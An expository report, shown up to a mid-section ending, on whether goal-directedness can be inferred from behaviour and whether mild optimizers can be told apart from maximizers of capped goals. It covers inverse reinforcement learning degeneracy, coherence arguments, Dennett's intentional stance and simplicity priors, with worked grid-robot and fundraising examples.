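# Can Simplicity Priors and Measures of Goal-Directedness Tell Mild Optimizers from Maximizers?

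## Why every policy is optimal for some reward function

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour serves some end. A mouse that crosses a maze to reach cheese is goal-directed, as is a chess program that forces mate, but a stone that rolls into a valley is not. People disagree about whether thermostats are.

In agent foundations, the field that studies agents and goals as mathematical objects, the natural first definition, borrowed from optimization, is that a system has a goal if its behaviour is the best possible for that goal. But any behaviour is the best possible for some goal, a fact this report calls rationalizability, so every system has a goal under this definition. The proposed repairs give some goals more weight than others. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer attributes goals where doing so helps predict behaviour. Other proposals favour goals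 with short descriptions, or compare a goal's predictions with those of chance.

Some theorists hope to build systems that optimize mildly, favouring better outcomes without pushing for the very best. An observer who can explain behaviour only as maximization will describe such a system as a maximizer of some more modest goal. Whether any measure can tell mild optimizers from maximizers depends on how much freedom there is in choosing a reward function that rationalizes the behaviour.

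### A robot on nine squares

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical rewards. For example, suppose a cleaning robot moves around a three-by-three grid whose squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. A charging dock is on square 9. The robot's *state* is the square it occupies. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is.

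A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest policies are deterministic and assign one fixed move to each square, so each fits in a table of nine entries. There are 4⁹ = 262,144 such tables.

A *reward function* R(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. Suppose a move earns 1 if it ends on the dock and 0 otherwise, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor of 0.9. From square 8, the robot can reach the dock in one move and stay there by pushing against the wall, for a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From square 1, the dock is four moves away, so the best total is 7.29. A policy is *optimal* if no policy has a higher expected total from any square.

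Of the 262,144 tables, 32 are optimal for this reward. On squares 1, 2, 4 and 5 the moves right and down shorten the route equally, and on the dock itself pushing right or pushing down works equally well. Which of the 32 tables a maximizer follows depends on its tie-breaking rule, that is, on how it chooses among actions that are equally good for its goal. Here is one of the 32, next to a table that somebody might fill in by rolling a four-sided die:

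| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing policy | right | right | down | right | right | down | right | right | right |
| Dice policy | left | down | left | up | right | left | up | left | up |

Under the dice policy, the robot ends up either pressed against the wall in square 1 or moving back and forth between squares 5 and 6 forever, and people wouldn't normally call either of these a goal.

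### Two rewards that fit anything

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and looks for a reward function that the policy optimizes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems. The modern formulation comes from Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterizes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The paper calls the problem with this set "degeneracy", meaning that the set is large and some of its members are useless as explanations.

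Their central result is short enough to state. In the version that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, where rewards belong to squares instead of moves, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward of each square, and γ is the discount factor. P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving from each square to each other square when the robot follows π and when it always takes action a. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each square under π. The inequality compares the expected value of the next square under π with that under a, and π is optimal if no action a gives a higher value from any square.

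If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for every policy and every action, so the inequality holds. The same is true for any other constant. If every move on the grid earns 1, the homing robot, the dice robot, and a robot that spins in a corner all collect 10 from any starting square. All 262,144 tables are optimal, and so is every randomized policy.

Watching the robot for longer or moving the walls cannot rule out the constant reward. Amin and Singh studied an observer who can place the agent in one environment after another. If the observer can choose any dynamics, a small number of well-chosen environments determines the reward of a perfectly optimal agent, up to its units and zero point. The exception is the constant reward, because an indifferent agent may behave in any way, including exactly as an agent with a goal would. Amin and Singh therefore don't require the observer to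 recognize indifference in order to succeed. That convention is sensible if one already knows that the agent has a goal, but it doesn't help to establish whether the agent has one.

Constant rewards also arise naturally. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes a mouse wandering a grid that contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that searches with perfect skill looks the same as one that wanders aimlessly.

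It is tempting to ban constant rewards and be done, but a second construction gets round the ban. For a deterministic policy π, define

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

The reward R_π is 1 whenever the robot does what π does and 0 otherwise. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists it, along with the zero reward, as a degenerate way to account for a policy. On the grid, R_π for the dice policy consists of 36 numbers, one for each combination of square and move. Nine of them are ones, matching the moves in the bottom row of the table (left in square 1, down in square 2, and so on). A robot that follows the dice policy receives 1 at every step, for a total of 10, which is the maximum. A robot that departs from the table in any square receives nothing for that move and at most 9 afterwards, so the dice policy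 is the only optimal policy for this reward. Judged by fit, it is a better example of goal pursuit than the homing policy, which is tied for optimal with 31 others.

The same method works for each of the 262,144 tables. A reward of this kind can also make a policy that randomizes optimal, but never uniquely so. If a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time is optimal, both moves must tie for best, so a policy that always goes left is optimal too. This limit matters because mild optimizers often randomize.

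Even if a proper goal should concern only where the robot ends up, so that rewards can't depend on moves, the dice policy is still optimal for some reward function. The restriction removes R_π in its raw form and makes some tables harder to explain. But the dice policy never enters squares 3, 8 or 9, and it leaves them at once if it starts there. It is therefore optimal for a robot with an aversion to those squares, whose reward is −1 for ending a move on any of them and 0 for ending it elsewhere. The goal class, meaning the set of reward functions that an observer is allowed to attribute, has to shrink a good deal further before it excludes much.

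### Shah's argument about coherence

Rationalizability matters today because of a dispute about advanced AI. The background to the dispute is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, those preferences maximize the expected value of some utility function. Coherence arguments give a reason to obey the axioms. For example, someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap cocoa for tea can pay three pence and end up with the original cup.

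From there, the argument goes, people could not expect to catch a far more intelligent system in such lapses, because the system would notice them first, so they should model it as a maximizer of expected utility. The argument concludes that such a system is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed the middle step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He argued that any deterministic policy perfectly maximizes the utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the policy would take action a after the history h, and 0 otherwise. This is the same construction as R_π, with whole histories in place of squares. We therefore learn nothing about what a system does from knowing that it maximizes the expectation of some utility function. Shah's standing example is a robot that only twitches, which maximizes a utility function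 that rates each twitch above every alternative.

The theorem does not rule out the construction. Most of its axioms concern gambles, so they impose no constraint when each action leads to a known result. The remaining requirement is that preferences be transitive, and an observer can satisfy it by ranking whatever history occurred above all the others.

Shah challenged only the inference from intelligence to goal-directedness. He set aside the separate claim that people are particularly likely to build goal-directed systems, and the construction does not count against that claim.

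The replies mostly don't dispute the logic. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* grants that the argument is technically sound and looks for the missing connection in program length. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence still pushes systems that way. Shah has accepted that the old argument works if one starts by assuming that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. In his view, that assumption already contains the conclusion. He seems right, and the point applies well beyond AI risk. The conclusion depends on which goals an observer considers plausible before observing the agent, and the theorem doesn't specify those goals.

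### Going all the way and stopping short

So far "optimal" has meant doing the best possible, but many goal-directed systems do less than that. Suppose a parent is raising money for a school trip that costs £2,000, and let U be the sum raised.

A *strong optimizer*, or maximizer, always takes an action with the highest expected value for its goal. If the parent is a strong optimizer for U, and a campaign on every doorstep in the county would bring in the most money, the parent runs that campaign and raises far more than the £2,000.

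A *mild optimizer* favours better outcomes for its goal but is designed to stop short of the best. If the parent is a mild optimizer for U, they think of things parents ordinarily do, such as bake sales and raffles, and pick one that tends to do well. The quantilizer makes this idea precise by sampling from the best fraction of a range of ordinary actions.

The third possibility is a maximizer with a *capped goal*, a utility function that stops rising once it reaches a threshold. Here that function is min(U, 2,000), so anything raised beyond £2,000 counts for nothing. The cap does not limit the effort spent on securing the first £2,000. Suppose that the bake sale raises £2,000 with probability 0.95, that the county-wide campaign raises at least £2,000 with probability 0.999, and that each otherwise raises nothing. The expected capped values are £1,900 and £1,998, so a parent who maximizes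 the capped goal chooses the campaign.

But if both plans are certain to reach £2,000, they tie, and the choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. A parent who breaks ties in favour of less work holds the bake sale, and nobody can tell this parent from the mild optimizer that afternoon.

### Units of evidence

To compare explanations of behaviour, we need to measure how well each one predicts the behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot starts in square 1 and reaches the dock by moving right twice and then down twice.

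One explanation is that the moves are random, each with probability 1/4. The four moves together then have probability 1/256, which is the *likelihood* of this explanation. A second explanation is noisy homing, in which the moves that shorten the route to the dock from each square share a probability of 0.9 equally and the remaining moves share 0.1. On squares 1 and 2, two moves shorten the route, so the observed move has probability 0.45. On squares 3 and 6, only one move does, and it has probability 0.9. Multiplying the four probabilities gives noisy homing a likelihood of about 0.164.

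Likelihoods become tiny as observations accumulate, so people usually add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, equal to about 1.44 bits. The *log-likelihood* of chance is −5.55 nats and that of noisy homing is −1.81 nats. The highest possible log-likelihood is zero, which means the observed behaviour was certain under that explanation.

The ratio of two likelihoods is the *Bayes factor*, here 0.164 divided by 1/256, or about 42 in favour of homing. An observer multiplies the prior odds by this factor. Someone who first thought chance a hundred times as probable as homing should now put the odds of homing at 42 to 100. In nats, the shift in log-odds is the difference between the log-likelihoods, 3.74.

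If a table contains the four observed moves, the hypothesis that the robot maximizes R_π for that table has a log-likelihood of exactly zero, the highest possible. This contrived goal makes the moves about 6 times as likely as noisy homing does. But the observer chose the table after seeing the moves. An observer who gave equal weight beforehand to all 262,144 R_π hypotheses would find that 1,024 of the tables contain the four moves. That is one in 256, the same likelihood as blind chance. This observer would also have no idea what the robot will do in square 5. When every policy has its own goal and all the goals get equal weight, attributing goals to the robot predicts its moves no better than chance.

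*Entropy* measures how uncertain a policy's next move is. For a single square it is −Σ p ln p, summed over the available moves, where p is the probability of each. A deterministic policy has an entropy of 0, and blind chance over four moves has the maximum, ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Noisy homing has an entropy of 1.02 nats in square 1, where two moves are good, and 0.43 in square 3, where only one is. Entropy is also the expected surprise, in nats, of an observer who knows the policy and sees its next move.

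The last of these notions, *description length*, applies to explanations themselves. An object's description length, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Any table for the grid takes 18 bits to write out as a list, two for each square. The homing table follows a rule (down on squares 3 and 6, otherwise right), while the dice table probably has no description shorter than the list. This difference hardly matters on nine squares, but on a grid of a million squares the list takes two million bits, while the homing rule barely grows.

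Description length depends on the programming language, or reference machine, used to measure it, a weakness that Armstrong and Mindermann stress. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and a contrived enough language can encode any chosen object in a single symbol. Even so, description length gives a first reason to distrust R_π. A description of R_π has to contain the policy and a brief instruction to reward agreement with it, so it is long when the policy has no pattern, while the reward for reaching the dock has a short description. A simplicity prior quantifies this difference by giving a hypothesis of description length K a weight of about 2 to the power of minus K.

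### Two questions for any escape

Any way around rationalizability must first show whether a system pursues a goal at all. It should distinguish the homing robot from the dice robot, even though each is optimal for some reward function. If the system does pursue a goal, the method must also show whether it pursues that goal mildly or fully maximizes a capped goal.

A method can correctly detect that an agent is pursuing a goal but fail to tell whether the agent is a mild optimizer or a maximizer. In the bake sale example, the parent's choice is consistent with three accounts: mild optimization of the money raised, full maximization of min(U, 2,000) with a lazy tie-breaking rule, and full maximization of the number of bake sales held. An observer could correctly conclude from any of these that the parent is pursuing a goal, but still wouldn't know which account is true.

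Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a tennis player's goal is to win the match or to win it within a certain margin. They find no general way to separate a goal from a more finely specified version of it, and they take this as one reason to deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure. The example alone doesn't support that conclusion. One match may fit both goals, but a player who still chases every ball when leading by a set and five games gives some evidence about margins. Telling mild optimization from a capped goal is harder, because we know neither the goal nor the planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns a goal into a policy. A planner that optimizes mildly for a more ambitious goal can produce the same behaviour as one that maximizes a smaller goal. The two would differ if someone offered the parent a drastic way to raise the chance of reaching £2,000 from 0.95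 to 0.999. The maximizer of the capped goal would accept, while the mild optimizer would probably keep baking.

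## The intentional stance: attributing goals because they predict

People routinely predict one another by assuming that others have desires and beliefs and act sensibly on them. You can predict that somebody will duck if you throw a brick at them, without tracing the light from the brick to their eye. Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He developed it from his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems* onwards, and the version most relevant to rationalizability is in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991).

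Dennett compared the intentional stance with two others. An observer taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. An observer taking the *design stance* predicts from what the parts are for, assuming that they work. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do that. When the predictions conflict, Dennett trusts the physical stance over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance. But the more reliable stances usually take far more calculation.

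A stone falls 4.9 metres and lands after one second. An observer could say that the stone wants to be at the centre of the Earth and believes that the way there is straight down. This correctly predicts the direction, but the observer still needs physics to predict the time, and someone who knows the physics learns nothing more by attributing a desire to the stone.

A thermostat is a less clear case. Suppose it switches the heating on whenever the room falls below 19°C. We can predict the switching by saying that it wants the room at 19°C and believes the room is too cold, which is far easier than using the physics of a bending metal strip. But the design stance predicts the switching just as easily, from one rule and without attributing any beliefs. It also predicts better in unusual cases. If somebody leaves a window open, an agent that wanted a warm room might try to get it closed, whereas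 the thermostat only keeps the heating on.

The intentional stance makes an enormous difference to predicting a chess computer. Dennett's example is one built in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. An observer who applies this rule is taking the physical stance and predicts the grid perfectly. Some shapes persist, such as the glider, a group of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal after four ticks. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders, and the "eaters" that consume them, has moved to the design stance. Predictions become much quicker, but they hold only if no stray debris gets in the way.

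In principle, such parts can form a general-purpose computer, and that computer can play chess. William Poundstone, whose book on the Game of Life Dennett draws on, estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across. Predicting its next move from the physical stance would require updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. From the intentional stance, one only has to work out White's best move. This prediction can be wrong because the program may play badly. Dennett estimates that the intentional stance usually rules out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. If the legal moves were otherwise equally likely, that would still save about 3.3 bits per move.

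### Descriptions shorter than the data

Dennett uses description length to explain why an observer can't see a chess player, or any other agent, wherever they like. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each, made by repeating ten black dots and ten white dots and then adding different amounts of random noise. Sending such a picture as a *bit map*, a list of every dot in turn, takes 900 bits. Following the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, Dennett counts the dots as random if no description is shorter than the bit map. A pattern in the data is real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody has found that description.

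If nine dots are wrong, each takes about ten bits to locate, so the whole picture takes about 90 bits plus the rule for the stripes. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a plain list of exceptions would be longer than the bit map, but an efficient code can still describe the picture in about 730 bits. Once noise has flipped half of the dots at random, the rule for the stripes saves no bits, and it no longer makes sense to say that the stripes are there.

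One could cheat by giving each picture a name and transmitting only that name, such as the single letter F. Dennett points out in a footnote that a general system of names has to cover every possible picture of 900 dots, so the longest name takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map. The contrived reward R_π, which rewards a robot for doing whatever it does, is a name of this kind. Every table of moves on the cleaning robot's grid has its own R_π, so specifying one takes the same 18 bits as writing out the table. An observer can always attribute a goal of this kind to a policy, but doing so never shortens the policy's description.

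This is a good answer, but it needs a qualification that the dot pictures don't show. Suppose somebody keeps lifting the dice robot onto random squares and records 1,000 of its moves. Given the squares, listing the moves takes 2,000 bits. The robot's table takes only 18 bits and is enough to predict every move, so there is a real pattern in the record. R_π contains the table and saves nearly as much, so this contrived goal passes the test if we compare it only with the raw data.

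But it does not improve on the table. So a goal has to do better than both the bit map and the best description that mentions no goals. The same comparison applies to the stances in the Game of Life, where describing the array as a chess player has to improve on describing it as a computer. The relevant quantity is description length given something already known. This is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, from which the philosopher Manolo Martínez and a co-author later derived a criterion for real patterns. Other proposals compare goals with rival explanations directly, by weighing agent hypotheses against device hypotheses with Bayes' rule or, in the case of MEG, by measuring how much a goal improves on chance.

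### Who decides what is useful

A being that could update trillions of cells in its head would have no need to describe them in terms of chess. People with different senses, knowledge or interests also notice different patterns. Dennett points out that chess masters can recall a real position after a glance but do much worse with the same pieces placed at random. One might conclude that whether something has goals depends on who is looking. Dennett attributes roughly this view to the philosopher Richard Rorty, who might hold that the success of everyday psychology is something its users agree to see.

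Dennett replies with the example of astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns that its followers agree they see. Nobody has ever got rich by betting on these patterns, though some people have by selling them. Observers have no say in whether their bets succeed, even though they choose where to look and how much effort to spend. According to the philosopher James McAllister, Dennett's account requires a real pattern to give an economical description and to carry over to new cases. The second requirement rules out a table of moves that an observer picks after seeing the moves.

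The reply allows for more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a very noisy picture. Jones uses the plain stripes and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works much harder for each bet. Both get rich, and the better system depends on how quickly one must decide, how much effort one can spare, and how dangerous mistakes are.

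The same can happen with people. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown each have an account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants, and both accounts predict her behavior well. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett denies that this makes Brown's account the right one, because Brown has also made wrong predictions, such as whether she would order steak or lobster, and dismissed them as noise. Two accounts could have equally good records over the long run and still differ on crucial cases, with no deeper fact to make one of them right. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such rival accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe one reality in different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because rival accounts can make incompatible predictions even when both are good.

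This looks bad for anyone who wants to tell mild optimizers from maximizers. Suppose Jones says that the parent raising money for the school trip is a mild optimizer of the sum raised, while Brown says that the parent fully maximizes min(U, 2,000) and is lazy about ties. Their predictions may agree through years of bake sales and differ only when somebody offers the county-wide campaign. If the parent accepts, Jones can treat that choice as noise.

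But he can't go on doing so. Dennett's stalemate requires no pattern in who wins, because the loser could use a pattern to improve his account. Brown winning whenever somebody offers a drastic plan would be such a pattern. So Dennett's indeterminacy doesn't make the distinction empty, as long as cases that distinguish the two accounts come up often enough. But a good overall record proves little about a rare kind of case, and the intentional stance alone doesn't determine which cases to create.

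### Goals and beliefs for every system

Dennett described his stances informally. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) built a mathematical counterpart to part of his account, with proofs in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leave open whether it really is one. They can therefore set aside the old disagreement over thermostats, which Russell and Norvig count as agents in their textbook and the philosopher Fred Dretske does not.

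Their observer knows the system's whole policy, meaning how it would act after every possible sequence of sensor readings, which is far more than one could learn by watching. The observer then looks for a *teleo-environment*, an imagined world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step, this world also registers whether there was a success, but the system never sees this. The observer may attribute a teleo-environment ε to a policy π if no other policy is more likely than π to achieve at least one success in ε. A teleo-environment therefore describes both the system's supposed beliefs about the world, which need not be true, and what it is supposedly trying to bring about there.

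Suppose the homing robot succeeds if it reaches the dock, and its battery has a one-in-ten chance of dying permanently before each move. A shortest route from square 1 takes four moves, so it succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Any longer route is less likely to succeed. What the robot does after it arrives doesn't affect whether it succeeds.

Every goal of this kind has the form of a capped goal, in which the system maximizes the expected value of min(N, 1), where N is the number of successes. The cap rules out fewer goals than it seems to, because a teleo-environment may make success more probable the more money the parent raises. If a sum of U pounds brings a single success with probability U/10,000, maximizing the probability of success is the same as maximizing the expected sum, for any sums up to £10,000. The framework does fix the planner, because the system has to maximize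 whatever goal the observer attributes to it, at least among the policies it is capable of.

A goal of succeeding once also affects which beliefs an observer can attribute to an agent. Suppose the agent's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to situation X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it leads to situation Y, where action B would bring the first. The agent can't tell X from Y. Its best action is B, even though X is nine times as probable, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer could therefore describe the agent as updating its beliefs on the assumption that the first move failed. The observer could also describe it as using ordinary Bayesian updating, but with a model of a slightly different world in which success never comes twice. McGregor and colleagues show that both kinds of description are available for any policy that is optimal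 among all policies, so even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its beliefs.

Their first result about goals is that every system has at least one description of this kind. Any system can be described as acting in a world where success never happens, because every policy is optimal there, just as it is under a constant reward.

The second result is that a description can pick out a policy as the only optimal one exactly when the policy is deterministic. To show that every deterministic policy has such a description, McGregor and colleagues construct a testing environment for it. At each step, the system succeeds with probability 3/4 if all its actions so far have matched the policy, and it can no longer succeed after its first departure. The sensor readings are random, so the test can reach any situation. A system that follows the policy forever succeeds with probability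 1. One that departs on its first move gets only one chance, so it succeeds with probability 3/4. One that departs on its tenth move still fails with a probability of about one in a million, so it is not optimal either.

Under this description, the dice robot acts as if it believed that any other move would ruin everything. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a belief would ever help explain a real agent. They also acknowledge that their framework does not rank the permissible descriptions or identify the systems for which the intentional stance is especially productive. It therefore formalizes when an observer may attribute goals, but not how much doing so helps with prediction, which was Dennett's reason for attributing them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that we can identify systems as agents just because their behaviour is optimal for something.

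### A mild optimizer that randomizes

The other half of the second result carries over a limit already familiar from reward functions: a policy that randomizes is never the only optimal one. Suppose that a policy amounts to drawing one of several policies π₁, π₂, … with probabilities α₁, α₂, … and then following it. Writing S(π, ε) for the probability that π succeeds in ε, we have

S(Σ α_k π_k, ε) = Σ α_k S(π_k, ε).

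The right side is an average, so some π_k does at least as well as the mixture. McGregor and colleagues prove that every randomizing policy splits up this way if the available policies are unrestricted.

Now suppose the parent is a quantilizer who picks at random from the best ten of 100 ordinary, equally weighted fundraising plans. Those ten would bring in between £2,000 and £9,000, and the other ninety less than £2,000. The parent is a maximizer under any goal that treats the ten plans as tied for best, such as the capped goal min(U, 2,000). No other goal qualifies, because the average value of the ten equals the maximum only if they are all equally good. The sum raised fails this test because the parent passes over the £9,000 plan nine times out of ten.

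The framework therefore describes the quantilizer as a maximizer of a capped goal that breaks ties at random. More data wouldn't change this, since the observer already knows every probability. The description doesn't explain the randomness, because a parent who always chose the bake sale would be just as optimal. It also leaves out the parent's preference for £9,000 over £2,000.

Agents with limited memory are an exception. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory about an absent-minded driver on a motorway whose exits all look alike. The driver wants the second exit but can't remember having passed the first. A driver who always continues or always turns off never succeeds. One who continues with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy for a driver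 without memory. The averaging argument fails because tossing a coin at every exit is different from tossing one at the start and sticking to the result. Tossing at every exit is an average of policies such as "continue once, then turn off", which the driver can't follow without memory.

A maximizer with no memory can also do best by randomizing, which gives the observer one more way to interpret a mild optimizer as a maximizer. Suppose a parent with no memory wants to hold one bake sale and one raffle over two weekends. The parent's best strategy is to toss a coin each weekend, which works half the time. A quantilizer behaves the same way if its best fraction each weekend consists of those two events, equally weighted. The parent randomizes to achieve the goal, while the quantilizer randomizes to avoid pursuing its goal too hard. To tell them apart, the observer would have to know how much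 each can remember, as well as what they choose.

### Consistency on the inside

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how the system works physically, and they set aside Dennett's question of which stance predicts better. The system is a machine with an internal state. At each step it receives an input and moves, perhaps at random, to a new state, and the state alone determines its output.

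To interpret the machine as an agent, an observer assigns a belief to each internal state and imagines a decision problem, called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The problem has a state hidden from the agent, sensor readings that carry some information about that state, and rewards. The interpretation is consistent if two conditions hold. First, whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to the new state must be the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' theorem. Second, the output in each internal state must be the optimal action for the belief assigned to it.

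In their worked example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1. The machine outputs 1 while the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise, and each input changes the number by a fixed formula. If we interpret the number as the probability that a hidden variable is 1, the formula applies Bayes' theorem to a control problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978, and switching outputs at 0.1188 is the optimal policy for that problem. This interpretation requires the machine's beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so it would still hold in a world nothing like Sondik's problem.

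For a given decision problem, this test is demanding because the updating must be exact, so a system that only approximates Bayes' theorem fails. But the observer also chooses the problem, so any machine without randomness can again be rationalized. The observer can let the hidden variable be a copy of the machine's own internal state, treat each state as certainty about that copy, and set the reward to 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state. Both conditions then hold for the dice robot as well as for Sondik's machine. The internal dynamics rule out many interpretations, but they don't by themselves separate systems with goals from systems without them.

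A quantilizer's classification depends on how it produces its randomness. If it uses a deterministic random-number generator, the copying trick applies, and it qualifies as a full maximizer of a contrived reward. If the randomness is genuine, one input can lead to ten different states with ten different outputs. Bayes' theorem requires all ten states to carry the same belief, but in Biehl and Virgo's definition each belief has just one optimal action. The quantilizer then has no consistent interpretation that treats the input as possible, so it doesn't qualify as an agent at all.

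## Simplicity priors over goals, and why they leave the goal open

McGregor and colleagues' framework lets an observer attribute many goals to one system but doesn't rank them. A simplicity prior ranks them by giving each reward function R an initial weight of about 2^(−K(R)), where K(R) is its description length. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a reward function that lists every move starts with a lower weight than one with a short description.

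### A long table and a short goal

Suppose the cleaning robot now works in a maze of a million squares with exactly one route between any two of them, and the observer has a map of the walls. The robot always takes the route to its dock. A plain list of its moves again takes two million bits, but describing the robot by its goal takes far fewer. Picking out one square in a million takes about 20 bits, and a program that searches the map for the route might take another 1,000.

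It takes 510 observed moves to offset the explanation's 1,020-bit penalty. Each move is certain if the robot is heading for the dock and has probability 1/4 if it is moving at random, so each provides 2 bits of evidence for the dock. After 520 moves, the odds favour the dock over chance by about a million to one. The observer can then predict moves from squares that the robot has never visited.

Chess is a more extreme case. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as an example of a task whose reward function nobody has to infer: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. No computer could store a table of the best move in every position, but the rules, that reward and an exhaustive search fit in a short program. Even Armstrong and Mindermann, the main critics of simplicity priors over goals, agree that a reward function is usually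 much shorter to describe than the policy it leads to.

### How much the language matters

The *invariance theorem* limits how much description lengths can depend on the reference machine. For any two general-purpose programming languages L and M there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for M written in L. Putting this interpreter in front of any M program turns it into an L program, so K_L(x) exceeds K_M(x) by at most the interpreter's length. An interpreter for L written in M gives the bound in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it doesn't depend on x.

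Suppose c is 10,000 bits. A change of language can then lengthen the dock explanation from 1,020 bits to at most 11,020, while a patternless table of two million bits still takes at least 1,990,000, so the dock explanation stays shorter. But the order of two goals may reverse if their lengths differ by less than 20,000 bits, because one can gain 10,000 bits while the other loses 10,000.

That is a problem for telling mild optimizers from maximizers, because their goals have descriptions of similar length. The capped goal min(U, 2,000) adds only an instruction to take a minimum and a number of about 11 bits to the description of U. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a small difference will hold across languages. One can require a reasonable language, but as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

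### Planners and rewards together

So far the observer has assumed that the robot maximizes. Real agents forget things, plan badly or stop early, and an observer who ignores this will mistake their errors for preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider an observer who has to infer the planner as well as the reward.

In their formalism, the planner p contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, meaning the planner turns that reward into that policy. They assume π is deterministic and the observer knows both π and the environment completely, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

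Compatibility doesn't rule out any reward function. For any π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given, so pairing that planner with any R gives a compatible pair. If the observer can choose any planner, the bake-sale parent's behavior is compatible with wanting as much money as possible, as little money as possible, or world peace.

Someone who wants to help could do badly because of this ambiguity. The *regret* of a policy for a reward function R is the best possible total reward minus the total the policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a helper follows, its regret for some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose the largest possible regret is M, and a policy π′ has that regret for R. If the helper's policy has a regret of at least M/2 for R, the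 result holds. Otherwise, the helper's policy gets at least M/2 more reward than π′ does. It then gets at least M/2 less than π′ when every reward is reversed, so its regret for −R is at least M/2.

The natural response is to put a simplicity prior on pairs of a planner p and a reward function R, weighting each pair by 2^(−K(p, R)). It seems that this prior should penalize a planner that ignores its input and happens to return exactly the right policy, since such a planner looks contrived.

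### Three pairs that always fit

Armstrong and Mindermann's objection starts from three degenerate pairs, which fit any deterministic policy π. The *indifferent planner* p_π returns π for every reward function. The *greedy planner* p_g takes the move with the highest immediate reward. For any planner p, its negative −p returns the policy that p would return for the negated reward function, so −p(R) = p(−R). R_π again rewards doing whatever π does.

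| Pair | What the robot wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows its table regardless of reward |
| (p_g, R_π) | To follow its table | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To depart from its table | Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward |

All three give the same moves. R_π has to contain the policy, but not as a list, so it can be much shorter than it seemed earlier. For the maze robot, a program for R_π can run the 1,020-bit search and output 1 if the robot made the move that the search returns. If the extra instructions take 60 bits, R_π and the greedy planner together take about 1,080 bits instead of two million. In the same way, a short program for any policy can be turned into a short program for its R_π.

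The general argument uses six *basic operations*: attaching the zero reward to a planner, attaching the greedy planner to a reward, running a planner on a reward to get a policy, reversing both halves of a planner-reward pair, turning a policy into its indifferent planner, and turning a policy into R_π. Each should take a few lines of code in an ordinary programming language. For example, finding the move with the highest reward takes a loop, a comparison and a variable for the best move so far.

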